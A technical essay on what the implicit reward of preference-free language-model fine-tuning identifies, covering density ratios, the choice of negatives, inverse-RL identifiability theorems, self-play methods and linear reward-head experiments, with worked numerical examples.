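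Training also fixes the unit of log(p/q), because the logistic function in the loss follows from Bayes' rule. A gap of 1 between two responses means that p/q is about 2.7 times as large for one as for the other. But if β plays no part in training, training does not fix the scale of the implicit reward. After supervised fine-tuning, for example, β has to be chosen before β log(π/π₀) can be computed. With q as the reference, A's reward is 1.10 if β is 1 and 0.11 if β is 0.1.

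Preference-trained reward models can fail to identify the reward's scale for a different reason. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed models that predict both an average reward and a noise level for each response. Doubling every reward and every noise level leaves all predicted preferences unchanged, so comparisons alone can't identify the scale. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this problem only because it fixes the noise in advance.

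Fang and colleagues recover both the scale and the shift with two extra labels per response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, a response that exceeds the first 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time must have an average reward of 1 and a noise level of 1. In their experiments, the labels came from the scores of another reward model or a language model judge, so those scores also determined the reward's zero point and unit. Preference-free training has no such labels.

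The density ratio can also fail to have a finite value. Raising the score of a response that occurs only among the demonstrations always lowers the loss, as does lowering the score of one that occurs only among the negatives. A response that neither distribution produces doesn't appear in the loss, so its reward depends entirely on how the network generalises. If the two distributions don't overlap at all, the loss doesn't even determine how the demonstrations rank against each other. For example, if A and B were always demonstrations and C and D always negatives, any score that put A and B far above C and D would bring the loss close to zero, whether A or B scored higher.

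In theory a language model avoids this, since it gives every response some probability. But a long response with a probability of e⁻³⁰⁰ will never turn up in a dataset, and common sampling settings discard unlikely tokens, which makes some probabilities exactly zero. Li, Fan and colleagues assume in their proof that p and q cover the same responses, then note that their own negatives violate the assumption, because a caption taken from another image has probability zero for the current image. The same problem arises with prompts, because the derivations assume unlimited demonstrations for each prompt, while many datasets contain only one. The network has to generalize from similar prompts, and no identification theorem guarantees that it does so correctly.

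### One set of demonstrations, many rewards

Suppose that training has recovered p exactly. To work out what the demonstrator valued, we need an account of how values lead to responses. The usual choice is the formula for KL-regularised reinforcement learning, applied to the demonstrator:

p(y | x) = b(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here r is the demonstrator's reward, and b is the base behaviour, meaning how the demonstrator would respond if every response were equally good. We observe only p. Dai and Du show that we can rewrite any energy-based model over a different base distribution by adjusting the energy to compensate. If we replace b with b′ and add β log(b/b′) to the reward, p stays the same.

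*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) uses the same exchange within reinforcement learning, rewriting the KL penalty as an entropy bonus plus an extra reward of β log π₀. The reference model can therefore count as part of the base or as part of the reward, and behaviour alone doesn't determine which.

The table shows four ways to explain the demonstrations in the four-response example. In each row β is 1, and the shift is chosen so that A has a reward of 0.

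| Base behaviour (A, B, C, D) | Reward (A, B, C, D) | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform: 0.25 each | 0, −1.10, −1.39, −2.48 | A, B, C, D |
| Base model: 0.20, 0.30, 0.20, 0.30 | 0, −1.50, −1.39, −2.89 | A, C, B, D |
| Same as p: 0.60, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | all equal |
| 0.862, 0.106, 0.029, 0.004 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | D, C, B, A |

The curt correct answer B ranks above the polite wrong answer C with a uniform base, but below it with the base model's probabilities. Correctness and politeness contribute separately to the reward in this example. Correctness adds 1.39 with either base, while politeness adds 1.10 with the uniform base and 1.50 with the base model, because the base model is polite less often than the uniform base.

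In the third row, the demonstrator has no preferences and writes this way out of habit. In the last row, the demonstrator likes the curt wrong answer D best but has such a strong habit of giving A that A still dominates. We can construct a row like this for any reward by setting b proportional to p exp(−r/β).

The implicit reward corresponds to the second row when the reference is the base model. This is an odd choice of reference for a human demonstrator, who didn't start from a language model's probabilities and adjust them. It makes more sense to read log(p/π₀) as the reward that would turn the reference model into an imitator of the demonstrator. The difference becomes obvious over several rounds of SPIN or SPACE, where the reference changes each time. If the first round reaches p, the second has p as both its reference and its optimum, so the reward is zero for every response even though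 the demonstrator's values haven't changed.

The choice of base also matters if someone reuses the reward to train another model. Suppose the new model gives each of the four responses a probability of 0.25. Training it with the reward from the first row would change these probabilities to 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, while the reward from the second row would change them to 0.65, 0.15, 0.16 and 0.04, even though the two rewards explain the original demonstrations equally well.

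### What the theorems on inverse reinforcement learning allow

Even when the base is known, behaviour with several steps doesn't uniquely determine the demonstrator's reward. Reinforcement learning describes such behaviour as a Markov decision process, in which an agent takes an action in a state, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives later rewards less weight. In text generation, the state can be the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token.

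Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which changes to a reward leave the best behaviour unchanged. Their answer is potential shaping. Assign any number Φ(s) to each state s, and for a move from s to s′ add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) sets out the proof. Potential shaping subtracts the same amount, Φ(s), from the long-run value of every action in state s, so the best action remains the best. Klassen also recalls a bicycle-riding experiment that used a different kind of bonus. The researchers rewarded the agent for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. A potential-based bonus would have subtracted on each return what it had added on the way out. Ng and colleagues proved that potential shaping is also necessary, because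 any other added reward can change the best behaviour unless we know more about the environment. They set aside multiplying the reward by a positive constant, which never changes the best behaviour.

The total reward for a response is better determined than the credit for any token within it. When γ = 1, the intermediate values of Φ cancel in the sum over a complete response. If Φ is zero once the response ends, only −Φ of the prompt remains, which shifts the total by an amount that depends on the prompt. The token rewards can vary more. A three-token response could have rewards of 0, 0 and 3, or of 5, −4 and 2, provided that the rewards for other responses beginning with the same tokens change to match.

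Shaping keeps the best behaviour, but demonstrators vary their responses. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied agents that maximise reward plus an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness. This makes every action possible and is equivalent to assuming a uniform base. They proved that for any behaviour π that gives every action positive probability, and any function v of the state, exactly one reward makes π optimal and gives each state the long-run value v:

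reward(s, a) = β log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next states)

Here β is the weight of the entropy bonus. With 10 states and 5 actions, there are 50 rewards to find, but the action probabilities in each state sum to one, so behaviour supplies only 40 independent numbers. The 10 missing numbers are the values of v, which is why v is free.

If the action is a whole response and the conversation then ends, there is no next state, and the formula reduces to β log π(y | x) + v(x). With a non-uniform base b, it becomes β log(π(y | x)/b(y | x)) + v(x). This is the implicit reward plus a prompt-dependent shift, so for single responses the theorem about demonstrators agrees with the derivation of the density ratio, as long as we know b and β.

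Cao and colleagues also show how to remove most of the remaining freedom. If two agents share a reward but have different discount factors, or actions with sufficiently different consequences, their combined behaviour identifies the reward up to one constant for all states. This doesn't help with single responses, because there is no next state. The discount factor and the consequences drop out of the formula, and each agent's behaviour leaves the same v(x) undetermined. The theorem could apply to longer conversations, where a response affects what the user writes next.

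*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) extended this analysis to several kinds of data. How much we can learn from the data depends heavily on how the demonstrator chooses. If the demonstrator always gives the best response, we learn which response is best and little about the rest. If they choose each response with probability proportional to an exponential of its value, we can also learn the sizes of the gaps between values. Similarly, perfectly consistent comparisons give only an order, while comparisons with this exponential kind of noise carry more information. All our information about the size of the demonstrator's preferences therefore comes from an assumption about the demonstrator's randomness.

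Skalse and colleagues also argue that ambiguity matters only if the rewards that fit the data would lead to different results in use. For example, the prompt-dependent shift doesn't affect someone's choice of the best of several responses to one prompt, but it can affect which responses they discard for scoring below a fixed threshold.

They also prove that if the reward may depend on the state that follows an action, the data may leave it almost completely unconstrained in a new environment where actions have different consequences. This result matters little for generating a single response, because adding a token to a text has only one possible outcome. It would matter for a model that uses tools or talks with users, because the outcomes of its actions are uncertain.

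### Demonstrators who make mistakes

So far we have assumed that the demonstrator follows a known rule for turning rewards into responses. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes a person as a reward together with a planner, the process that turns the reward into behaviour, including all the person's biases. Any reward is then compatible with any behaviour, because some planner ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. Watching the person in more environments doesn't solve this problem, though it helps with the ambiguity that Cao and colleagues studied.

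Choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour is not enough to identify their reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces its planner and reward. Any explanation contains enough information to generate the behaviour, and a short additional program can turn that behaviour into an absurd explanation, such as that the person cares about nothing and acts by rote, or that they value each action simply because they take it. These absurd explanations are therefore almost as short as the shortest possible one. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also adds very little length, so a person who pursues a goal competently is about as simple to describe as one who pursues the opposite goal and always fails.

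Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. They also conjecture that sensible explanations are much longer, and support this with examples of how much detail an account of human bias needs, such as why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The problem with simplicity remains even without this conjecture, because a reward and its opposite are about equally simple.

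The formula p = b exp(r/β)/Z allows both absurdities. For the person who acts by rote, b = p and the reward is zero. Changing the signs of r and β together leaves p unchanged, so taking β to be positive assumes that the demonstrator tends to choose what they value.

Ordinary errors can also distort the estimated reward. Suppose the writer in the four-response example always wants to be correct but is mistaken about the facts one time in five. The formula gives correctness a value of 1.39, which implies only a mild preference for being right. The true value could be far higher, because the wrong answers came from ignorance. Another 10,000 demonstrations by the same writer would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

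### The price of a definite answer

To treat the implicit reward as the demonstrator's reward, one can assume that the base behaviour is the reference model, that β has a known positive value, and that the demonstrator chooses responses according to the formula. These assumptions make the reward unique up to a prompt-dependent shift. People make similar assumptions whenever they infer someone's wants from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions and regard them as unavoidable, because people understand one another and cannot have learned to do so from observation alone.

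This reply is valid, but we can't tell from the demonstrations whether the assumptions are true. With any base, the formula exactly fits any p that gives every response positive probability, so a wrong assumption never shows up as a poor fit. Skalse and colleagues note that human demonstrations are rarely optimal or random in exactly the assumed way. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a wrong model of the human reward can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

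Another response is to choose one of the rewards that fit and estimate it accurately. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this with a least-squares rule and derives guarantees for finite data. The rule makes clear what the method estimates, but neither it nor the language model's own convention shows that the demonstrator has the chosen reward.

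A better test would vary the base model. Suppose the same people choose among drafts from two models with different, known probabilities. If they choose according to the formula, the log-ratio of their choice frequencies to each model's probabilities should give the same reward gaps between responses for both models. If the gaps differ, at least one assumption is wrong. Ordinary fine-tuning data, in which people write responses from scratch, don't allow this check.

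### Whether the model pursues its implicit reward

Suppose we could settle all the questions about the demonstrator. It still wouldn't follow that the trained model has a goal. To see why, take any model π that gives every response positive probability, and compute its implicit reward r = β log(π/π₀). Now ask how well some other model π′ would do at maximising this reward with the usual KL penalty. Its score is

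(average of β log(π/π₀) under π′) − β KL(π′ ‖ π₀) = −β KL(π′ ‖ π)

The terms in π₀ cancel, so the best possible score is zero, and only π′ = π achieves it. Every model, even one with random weights, is therefore the unique optimum for its own implicit reward. The reference model, for example, is optimal for a reward of zero everywhere.

The same argument applies to a die as well as to a language model. Suppose the reference is a fair die, and a loaded die lands on six half the time and on each other number a tenth of the time. With β = 1, the loaded die is optimal for a reward of 1.10 for a six and −0.51 for anything else. These rewards only restate the probabilities, so they aren't evidence that the die has a preference for six.

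Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues similarly point out that the numbers a language model computes for its next token are always the correct long-run values for some reward, although that reward may be erratic. Cao and colleagues' general theorem covers every behaviour in which all actions are possible. Since an implicit reward always exists, finding one is not evidence that the model has a goal.

Evidence would have to come from a result that could have turned out differently. One such result would be that a short description of the reward accounts for a large amount of behaviour. In the four-response example, the log-ratio follows exactly from 1.39 for correctness and 1.50 for politeness. This is weak evidence because the two numbers replace only three gaps. If two numbers accounted for thousands of responses to new prompts, that would be a real discovery about the model.

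We could also use the description to make predictions. Suppose the reference model answers a new, harder question correctly 20% of the time. A value of 1.39 for correctness multiplies the odds of a correct answer by four, so the trained model should be correct 50% of the time. We should fix the description before looking at the trained model's answers, because if the reward may take any value for each new prompt, some reward will fit whatever the model does.

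A second kind of evidence would be a single reward that explains behaviour in several environments. Some reward always explains behaviour in one environment, but Cao and colleagues allow that none may explain behaviour in two. In the example with 10 states and 5 actions, behaviour in two environments supplies 80 independent numbers, but the reward has only 50 values to fit them. Most pairs of behaviours would therefore have no reward in common, so finding one would be informative.

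For a language model, this would require settings where the same response has different consequences. A model that pursues correct answers might look up a fact when it has a search tool, ask a question when the prompt is ambiguous, and answer directly when it can do neither. A model that has only learned to produce text resembling correct answers would be less likely to change its approach.

Such a test needs care, because the implicit reward may not carry over to a new setting even if the model does have a goal. Dai and Du explain that learning behaviour directly gives each action a score that already includes its expected future effects. If those effects change, the old scores can be wrong even though the underlying reward is the same. An experimenter would therefore have to propose a reward for outcomes, work out what behaviour it implies in the new setting, and compare that with what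 the model does. Evidence from inside the model would also help, such as a quantity that tracks the proposed reward and changes the model's choices as predicted when researchers alter it.

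## Choosing the negatives and what each choice rewards

The log-ratio log(p/q) depends on the negatives as much as on the demonstrations, and whoever runs the training chooses the negatives. Changing the negatives while keeping the same demonstrations can reverse which of two responses gets the higher reward.

### The cancellation rule

Suppose we want the reward to ignore some feature n of a response, such as its length. Write c for everything else about the response. The probability of a response is the probability of c times the probability of n given c, so the log-ratio splits into two parts:

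log [p(y | x) / q(y | x)] = log [p(c | x) / q(c | x)] + log [p(n | c, x) / q(n | c, x)]

If n has the same distribution in demonstrations and negatives given c, the last part is zero. More generally, anything that has the same distribution in demonstrations and negatives, conditional on everything else, drops out of the log-ratio.

*Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards* (2025) contains the same rule for a task where a model's written reasoning has to pick out the true image from K candidates. If weather and photographic style are statistically identical across the candidates, knowing them leaves each candidate with a 1/K chance of being the true image, so the model can earn a reward only through other features, such as road layout.

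The condition "once c is known" is easy to overlook. In the invented table below, exactly half of the demonstrations and exactly half of the negatives are long.

| Response | p | q | p/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 0.32 | 0.02 | 16 |
| Correct, short | 0.48 | 0.18 | 2.67 |
| Wrong, long | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.375 |
| Wrong, short | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.0625 |

Even so, a long answer has six times the density ratio of a short one, whether both are correct or both are wrong. Among correct answers, 40% of demonstrations are long but only 10% of negatives. Among wrong answers, the shares are 90% and 60%. Demonstrations are more often long in both groups, and the overall shares agree only because the negatives contain more wrong answers, which tend to be long. To remove length from this reward, we would have to match it separately among correct and wrong answers. Li, Fan and colleagues give a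 table with equal overall lengths where the effect of length reverses depending on the content, so that the density ratio is 4 for some combinations of length and content and 1/4 for others.

### One model with two rewards

In the four-response example, 80% of the demonstrations are correct, and 75% of both the correct and the wrong answers are polite. This makes it easy to construct negatives that match the demonstrations in only one respect. Style-matched negatives are polite 75% of the time but correct only half the time, while correctness-matched negatives are correct 80% of the time and polite half the time.

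| Response | p | Style-matched q | log(p/q) | Correctness-matched q | log(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, polite | 0.60 | 0.375 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| B: correct, curt | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.47 | 0.40 | −0.69 |
| C: wrong, polite | 0.15 | 0.375 | −0.92 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| D: wrong, curt | 0.05 | 0.125 | −0.92 | 0.10 | −0.69 |

Style-matched negatives reward only correctness, which adds 1.39 to the implicit reward. Correctness-matched negatives reward only politeness, which adds 1.10. The curt correct answer B therefore gets a higher reward than the polite wrong answer C with style-matched negatives, and a lower one with correctness-matched negatives.

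If the source of the negatives is also the reference model and λ = 1, SPIN's optimum is p in both cases. The two trained models then assign the same probability to any given response, but the implicit reward favors being right in one and being polite in the other. This difference comes entirely from the reference, so we can't detect it by studying the trained models alone, and publishing such a model without its reference leaves its implicit reward undefined.

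With a fixed reference, different negatives produce different trained models. If the reference is the base model, with probabilities of 0.20, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.30, the paired loss with λ = 1 has an optimum proportional to π₀ × p/q. Style-matched negatives then give probabilities of 0.32, 0.48, 0.08 and 0.12, so the model is right 80% of the time, like the demonstrators, but polite only 40% of the time, like the base model. Correctness-matched negatives give 0.33, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.17, which raises politeness to 67% and leaves correctness at 50%.

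A feature that cancels therefore stays as it was in the reference. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) proves a similar result for flow-matching generators, which turn random noise into samples step by step. When a density-ratio reward depends only on certain features, reinforcement learning changes how often each combination of those features occurs, but not the relative probabilities of outputs that share the same combination.

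Politeness reached 67% in the example, short of the demonstrators' 75%, because the base model is polite less often (40%) than the negatives (50%). The reward triples the odds of a polite answer, since the demonstrators' odds of 3 divided by the negatives' odds of 1 is 3. This raises the base model's odds from 2/3 to 2, which is a rate of 67%. The trained model matches the demonstrators' rate for a feature only if the base model and the negatives have the same rate.

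Mixing the two kinds of negatives half and half rewards both features, but less than either kind rewards its own feature. Correctness is now worth 0.90 among polite answers and 0.54 among curt ones, and politeness is worth 0.71 among correct answers and 0.35 among wrong ones. This is because the mixture averages the probabilities in q rather than adding the rewards. To get the full 1.39 and 1.10 together, the negatives would have to be correct half the time and, independently, polite half the time.

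### Responses to other prompts

Demonstrations written for other prompts make cheap negatives, because they already exist. If we draw them from the whole dataset, q is the overall distribution of responses, p(y), averaged over prompts. The reward is then

log [p(y | x) / p(y)] + c(x)

The first term is the pointwise mutual information between the prompt and the response. It measures how much more often the response occurs with this prompt than in general.

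Pointwise mutual information measures association, and a wrong answer can be as closely associated with a prompt as a correct one. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 equally common prompts, and a response occurs with only one of them. Its overall probability is a thousandth of its probability given that prompt, so its pointwise mutual information is log 1,000, or about 6.9. The value is the same for the most typical answer and for a rare mistake, as long as neither occurs with other prompts. A stock reply that demonstrators give equally often to every prompt gets zero, even where it is the best reply.

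Li, Fan and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a model in which each response has a topic and is either correct or incorrect. If the same fraction of responses is correct for every prompt and topic, that fraction appears in both p and q and cancels, so only the topic affects the reward.

Quality doesn't always cancel out of the reward, and the reward can even favor the worse answer. Suppose the prompts are yes-or-no questions and demonstrators answer yes 90% of the time overall. For one question, the right answer is yes, and 70% of demonstrators give it. The pointwise mutual information is log(0.7/0.9) = −0.25 for yes and log(0.3/0.1) = 1.10 for no. The wrong answer gets the higher reward because demonstrators answer no three times as often on this question as they do overall, even though most of them still answer yes.

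Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, used negatives of this kind to train separate reward models, which output a score rather than text. They split passages of web text into a 512-token prefix and a 1,024-token continuation, and trained the reward model to score the true continuation above the others in the same batch. They argue that the continuations in a batch tend to share topic, style, vocabulary and length, so the model has to learn whether a continuation fits its prefix.

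The cancellation rule supports this argument, but how much cancels depends on the batch. If every passage comes from a different document, topic alone may identify the true continuation, so the reward can depend mostly on topic. Passages from the same document share its topic and style, so when a batch contains several of them, the reward has to depend on something finer. Fan and colleagues found that cutting mid-sentence worked better than cutting between sentences, and they attribute this to the finer distinctions required when each batch contains more neighbouring passages.

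This kind of batch also never uses a prefix's true continuation as a negative for that prefix, so the optimal score is infinite for a continuation that could not have followed any other prefix. Fan and colleagues keep scores finite by penalizing large ones, so the penalty partly determines the size of the reward.

Language models can also learn directly from mismatched contexts. *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* (2024) describes a method that fine-tunes a language model to follow written principles without preference labels. It takes several sets of principles for the same query and trains the model to match each response to the set used to generate it. This rewards responses that fit their own set of principles better than the others. Anything that all the sets encourage equally, such as answering the query at all, cancels out of the reward.

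### Edited copies

The negatives so far have been independent of the demonstration they are paired with. An edited copy isn't, and this changes the derivation. Write K(v | u) for the probability that editing response u produces response v. Two responses u and v can form a training pair in two ways. Either a demonstrator wrote u and the edit produced v, which has probability p(u)K(v | u), or a demonstrator wrote v and the edit produced u, which has probability p(v)K(u | v). As with ranking NCE, the best score gap for the pair is the log of the ratio:

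s(u) − s(v) = log [p(u) K(v | u)] − log [p(v) K(u | v)]

Ceylan and Gutmann (2018) derived this expression for models of images and other data in *Conditional Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalised Models*. If the negative doesn't depend on the demonstration, K(v | u) is just q(v), and the score is log(p/q) again. If each edit is as likely as its reverse, K cancels and the gap is log p(u) − log p(v). The reward is then log p, which measures how common a response is among the demonstrations without comparing it to a noise distribution.

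When an edit is more likely in one direction than the other, Ceylan and Gutmann add the log-ratio of the two K's to the classifier, so that the rest of the score still converges to log p plus a constant. The paired losses for language models lack this correction, so any asymmetry in the editing rule becomes part of the reward. If a rule turns "about 50" into "50" twice as often as it does the reverse, the reward of "about 50" rises by log 2, or 0.69, relative to "50", whatever the demonstrators prefer. If an edit never happens in reverse, such as deleting a citation, the optimal gap is infinite. Asymmetric rules can also require gaps that no single score satisfies, and the optimum is then a compromise.

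#### How edits can reward correctness

Li, Fan and colleagues show how edited copies can reward quality where responses to other prompts don't. They consider an idealised edit that turns a correct response into an incorrect one on the same topic, and an incorrect one into a correct one. Nobody checks which is which, and training always treats the original as the demonstration. Let η (eta) be the fraction of originals that are correct, and let Δ be the score of the correct version minus the score of the incorrect one. The original is the correct version with probability η, so the expected loss is

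η log(1 + exp(−Δ)) + (1 − η) log(1 + exp(Δ))

Its derivative is σ(Δ) − η, where σ is the logistic function. Setting this to zero gives

Δ = log [η / (1 − η)]

With 80% of originals correct, the margin is log 4 = 1.39. The margin is positive whenever more than half of the originals are correct, so training can rank correct responses higher even though the preferred response in some pairs is wrong. If only 30% are correct, as might happen with a popular misconception, the margin is −0.85 and the error gets the higher reward. This happens because the edit uses no independent information about which response is true, so the ranking is correct only if the demonstrators are right more often than not.

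A realistic edit has more than two outcomes. Suppose it replaces a colour word with any of ten other colours, all equally likely. Demonstrators name the right colour 80% of the time and each wrong one 2% of the time. Each replacement is as likely as its reverse, so the margin between the right colour and any particular wrong one is log(0.80/0.02) = 3.69. If the demonstrators were right just as often but their errors were spread over more colours, the margin would be larger.

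#### Why the pairing matters

The reward depends on how the demonstrations are paired with the edited copies, as well as on the overall distribution of those copies. In the four-response example, an edit that switches correctness and keeps style turns A into C, B into D, and the reverse. Among the edited copies, A, B, C and D then have probabilities of 0.15, 0.05, 0.60 and 0.20. If we shuffled the copies so that each demonstration was paired with a random one, the reward would be log(p/q) and correctness would be worth log 16 = 2.77. If each demonstration is paired with its own copy, correctness is worth log 4 = 1.39.

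Some training procedures mix the two. Li, Fan and colleagues compare every original in a batch of eight with every edited copy, so one comparison in eight pairs an original with its own copy. For two responses with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and an edit that swaps them, they calculate a best gap of log 11, which falls between the log 4 and log 16 of the pure cases.

The pairing also affects what the model learns about politeness, the feature that the edit doesn't change. With shuffled copies, training compares polite answers with curt ones. Politeness has the same distribution on both sides once correctness is known, so the best score gives it a value of zero. When each demonstration is paired with its own copy, training never compares a polite answer with a curt one, and we could add 10 to the score of every polite answer without changing the loss. The loss therefore doesn't determine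 the value of politeness, and a model that became polite 99% of the time could have the same loss as one that stayed at 40%. Which one we get depends on where training starts and how the network generalises.

Holding a feature constant within each pair is therefore weaker than making it cancel. Li, Fan and colleagues point out that editing one word of a caption keeps its length the same but doesn't force the reward to ignore length.

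The same problem limits comparisons between separately written answers. If training only pairs responses with their own edits, it doesn't determine the order of two demonstrations unless a chain of edits connects them. If a chain does connect them, their reward gap is the sum of the gaps along it, and small errors in each step can add up. Edited copies can also contain traces of the editing, such as a clause out of order or a spliced ending that doesn't follow. These traces are mostly absent from a model's own, unedited samples. Li, Fan and colleagues observe that the reward then ranks the samples by how little each one resembles an edited copy, and doesn't measure how wrong they are.

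### Weaker models and verified failures

Outputs from a weaker model differ from demonstrations in many ways at once, and the reward includes all of them, including some that have nothing to do with quality. Li, Fan and colleagues avoided model-written negatives in their main method because these would differ from human captions in author, length and style as well as in the facts.

Drawing negatives from a weaker model can also make the trained model outperform its demonstrators. Suppose the demonstrators are right 80% of the time and the weaker model is right 20% of the time. Their odds of being right are 4 and 1/4, a ratio of 16, so the implicit reward is higher for a right answer than for a wrong one by log 16, or 2.77. If the reference is the base model, whose odds of being right are 1, the optimum at λ = 1 has odds of 16, which means the trained model is right 94% of the time.

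The overshoot is welcome in this example, but it would affect any other feature in the same way. If 80% of the demonstrations are long, compared with 20% of the weaker model's answers and 50% of the reference model's, the trained model will write long answers 94% of the time. It doesn't overshoot on politeness here, but only because the weaker model and the reference model are equally polite.

To target errors more directly, we can sample several responses from one model, have an automatic checker mark each as a pass or a fail, and use the failures as negatives. If the passes serve as the demonstrations, the reward takes a simple form. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a response among the passes is

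π₀(y | x) × P(pass | x, y) / P(pass | x)

and its probability among the failures has the same form, with "fail" in place of "pass". Dividing one by the other cancels π₀, which leaves

log(p/q) = log [P(pass | x, y) / P(fail | x, y)] + c(x)

When the positives are a model's responses that pass a check and the negatives are its responses that fail, the learned reward is the log-odds that a response passes, plus a shift that depends on the prompt. The model's habits cancel because they shape both sets, except where they affect the checker's verdict. If the checker passes 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, the reward for a correct answer is higher than for a wrong answer to the same prompt by log 81, or about 4.39. If the checker never makes a mistake, no answer can appear in both sets, so the optimal gap is infinite.

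This reward covers only what the check measures. In one experiment, Li, Fan and colleagues trained a separate scoring head on captions that a checker had sorted by whether they mention objects missing from the picture, and they limit their claim about the result to such mentions. The method is also only loosely "preference-free", because the checker still judges each response, though it doesn't compare responses with each other.

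The cancellation disappears if we contrast the failures with demonstrations by someone else. In the four-response example, the base model's failures are 40% C and 60% D. The reward then favours politeness by 1.50 among wrong answers, because the demonstrators are more polite than the base model. The correct answers A and B never occur among the failures, so the loss doesn't determine their order.

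### The model's own samples

Self-play uses all of the model's samples as negatives, even the good ones, so it can penalise a model for being better than its demonstrators. If the model is right 90% of the time and the demonstrators 80% of the time, a correct answer gets a reward of log(0.8/0.9) = −0.12 and a wrong one gets log(0.2/0.1) = 0.69.

*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* argues that when the model's sample for a prompt is as good as the demonstration or better, the training signal becomes ambiguous or wrong, and the implicit reward may overfit to such pairs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed human target limits what SPIN can achieve.

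Self-play is unusual because its negatives improve during training. After t rounds, the negatives come from the model π_t, and the best reward for the next round is log(p/π_t) plus a shift. As π_t approaches p, this goes to zero for every response. In Wang and colleagues' SPACE, a reward of zero corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + μ) that the response is a demonstration, where μ is the number of negatives per demonstration. That is the share of demonstrations in the mixture, so the classifier assigns every response the base rate.

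SPIN with λ = 2 illustrates how fast the reward shrinks. If every round reaches its optimum, the remaining error halves each time. The table shows how the gap between the best response, A, and the worst, D, changes from the base model onward.

| Round | Reward gap against latest opponent | Log-ratio gap for this round | Sum of log-ratio gaps so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.89 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 2 | 1.45 | 0.72 | 2.17 |
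| 3 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 2.71 |

The reward gap is λ times the log-ratio gap, and here λ = 2. By the fourth round the reward gap has fallen to an eighth of its first value, although A is still as correct and polite as it was in the first round and D is no better. The sum in the last column approaches 2.89, the gap in log(p/π₀), where p is the distribution of the demonstrations and π₀ is the base model.

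The sum works because each model appears once on top and once underneath:

log(π₁/π₀) + log(π₂/π₁) + … + log(π_T/π_{T−1}) = log(π_T/π₀)

When we add the log-ratios from all the rounds, every model between the first and the last cancels. This is true regardless of how well each round went, and even if some of the negatives came from older models. The sum equals log(p/π₀) only if the final model has reached p. If λ changed between rounds, we have to add the log-ratios and not the rewards, because λ scales each round's reward differently.

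If β is the same in every round, the rewards add up, because each round multiplies the previous model's probabilities by exp(r/β), where r is that round's reward. So the final model is also the optimum of a single reinforcement-learning problem that starts from the initial model and uses the sum of all the rounds' rewards, with the same penalty β.

Wang and colleagues treat the shrinking reward as a defect and design T-SPIN's third sample to compensate for it. They reason that the latest model's samples still differ from the initial model's even when they no longer differ from the demonstrations. At that point, the best score for this comparison taken alone is log(p/π₀) plus a shift. We can get the same quantity from an ordinary SPIN run, without further training, by comparing the final model with the initial one.

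The log-ratio against the latest opponent is a poor substitute late in training. Once the model is close to p, it has little left to learn, so the difference between two successive models comes mostly from sampling noise and imperfect optimisation. Ranking responses by that difference could be close to random for a model that imitates its demonstrators very well.

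## Experiments on what different negatives teach

According to the theory, the negatives determine which differences between responses a reward measures. Two studies from 2026 are relevant, but they provide only indirect evidence about the implicit reward. Both train separate scoring models without preference labels instead of measuring the log-ratio of a fine-tuned language model.

### A linear head trained on altered captions

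Li, Fan and colleagues started from Qwen3-VL, an open model that takes in images and text, and froze all its weights. Each layer of the model produces a vector of numbers for every token in a caption. The researchers averaged the vectors from one intermediate layer and trained one weight for each number in the average, so the reward is a weighted sum. For the model with 2 billion parameters, this linear head has 2,048 weights.

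The positives were captions from PixMo, a public dataset of images with long human descriptions. The negatives were mostly altered copies of the same captions. In the set of 15,000 pairs behind most of the comparisons, 65% of the negatives swap words for colour, number, size or position, so a red fence might become blue. Another 17% end with the tail of a different caption, 10% reorder the sentences and drop some, and 8% are complete captions of other images. Li, Fan and colleagues used labelled data, from a benchmark called Multimodal RewardBench, only to choose the layer.

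Benchmarks for reward models contain pairs of responses in which the better one is known, and a model's score is the share of pairs it ranks correctly. On VL-RewardBench, which had no influence on the design, the head on the largest model (32 billion parameters) scored .724, against .658 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so it is now a modest standard. The same Qwen model, when asked to judge the pairs in words, beat the head by 4.7 points on another benchmark, MMRB2. Much of the head's ability comes from the frozen model. At 4 billion parameters, reading the last layer instead of the best one lowered the head's score by 5.8 points on the Multimodal RewardBench categories used to compare heads.

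The table gives results for the 2-billion-parameter model with different training pairs.

| Positive | Negative | What was trained | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human caption | Mostly altered copies | Linear head | .682 |
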